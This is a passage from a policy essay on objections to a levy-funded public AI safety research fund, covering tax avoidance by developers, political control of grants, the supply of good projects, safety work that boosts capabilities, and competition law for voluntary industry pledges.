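Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if the United States taxed AI, development would slow down or go elsewhere. This is a serious objection to a heavy tax on computing power, since a developer can train a model in another country and sell it to the same customers. The objection is much weaker against a small levy on domestic sales, which a company would owe wherever it was based. If 60 per cent of a developer's $50 billion of revenue came from American customers, a 0.1 per cent levy would raise $30 million. To avoid paying it, the developer would have to give up $30 billion of sales. A foreign developer that released its models for free would owe nothing, so the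 levy would still put a small extra burden on American firms competing with it.

Political control of the grants is harder to prevent. A government might use the fund to reward friendly universities, or refuse to fund research that could embarrass it. Under Sanders's bill, for example, the president would appoint all seven members of the board that ran the fund. Fixed terms, peer review and grants lasting several years would make interference more difficult. Romer's competing boards would go further by taking the choice away from officials, but they would give it to the companies. A later legislature could also spend the money on something else, whatever the original law said.

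Another objection is that there may be too few good projects. The Alignment Project's grants averaged roughly $600,000. At that size, a $50 million fund would need about 80 projects a year and a $500 million fund more than 800. Finding 80 seems realistic, but the larger fund would probably have to train researchers first or pay for more expensive experiments. Letting the fund carry over unspent money would reduce the pressure to accept weak applications.

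Some safety research, such as work on human feedback in training, also makes AI more capable, so a public fund could speed up the progress it was trying to make safer. The fund sells no products, so it has less reason than a developer to choose such work, and it could favour rigorous evaluations or studies of deceptive models. Some risk would remain, because a better understanding of how models work can help people build more capable ones. Reviewing results before publication would help, but it would mean sharing less.

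Competition law is mainly a problem for voluntary schemes. When rivals meet to agree what each will spend, they may also learn about one another's plans or agree to limit costly safety measures. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent nonprofit run their fund, with advice from civil society as well as industry. American law gives some protection to joint research that companies register with the government. Courts must weigh the research's benefits against its harms, and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not triple. A conditional pledge could reduce the risk further if each firm made its promise privately to the organiser, who announced only whether the total had reached the threshold. A levy needs no agreement between the firms, because the law sets what each pays.
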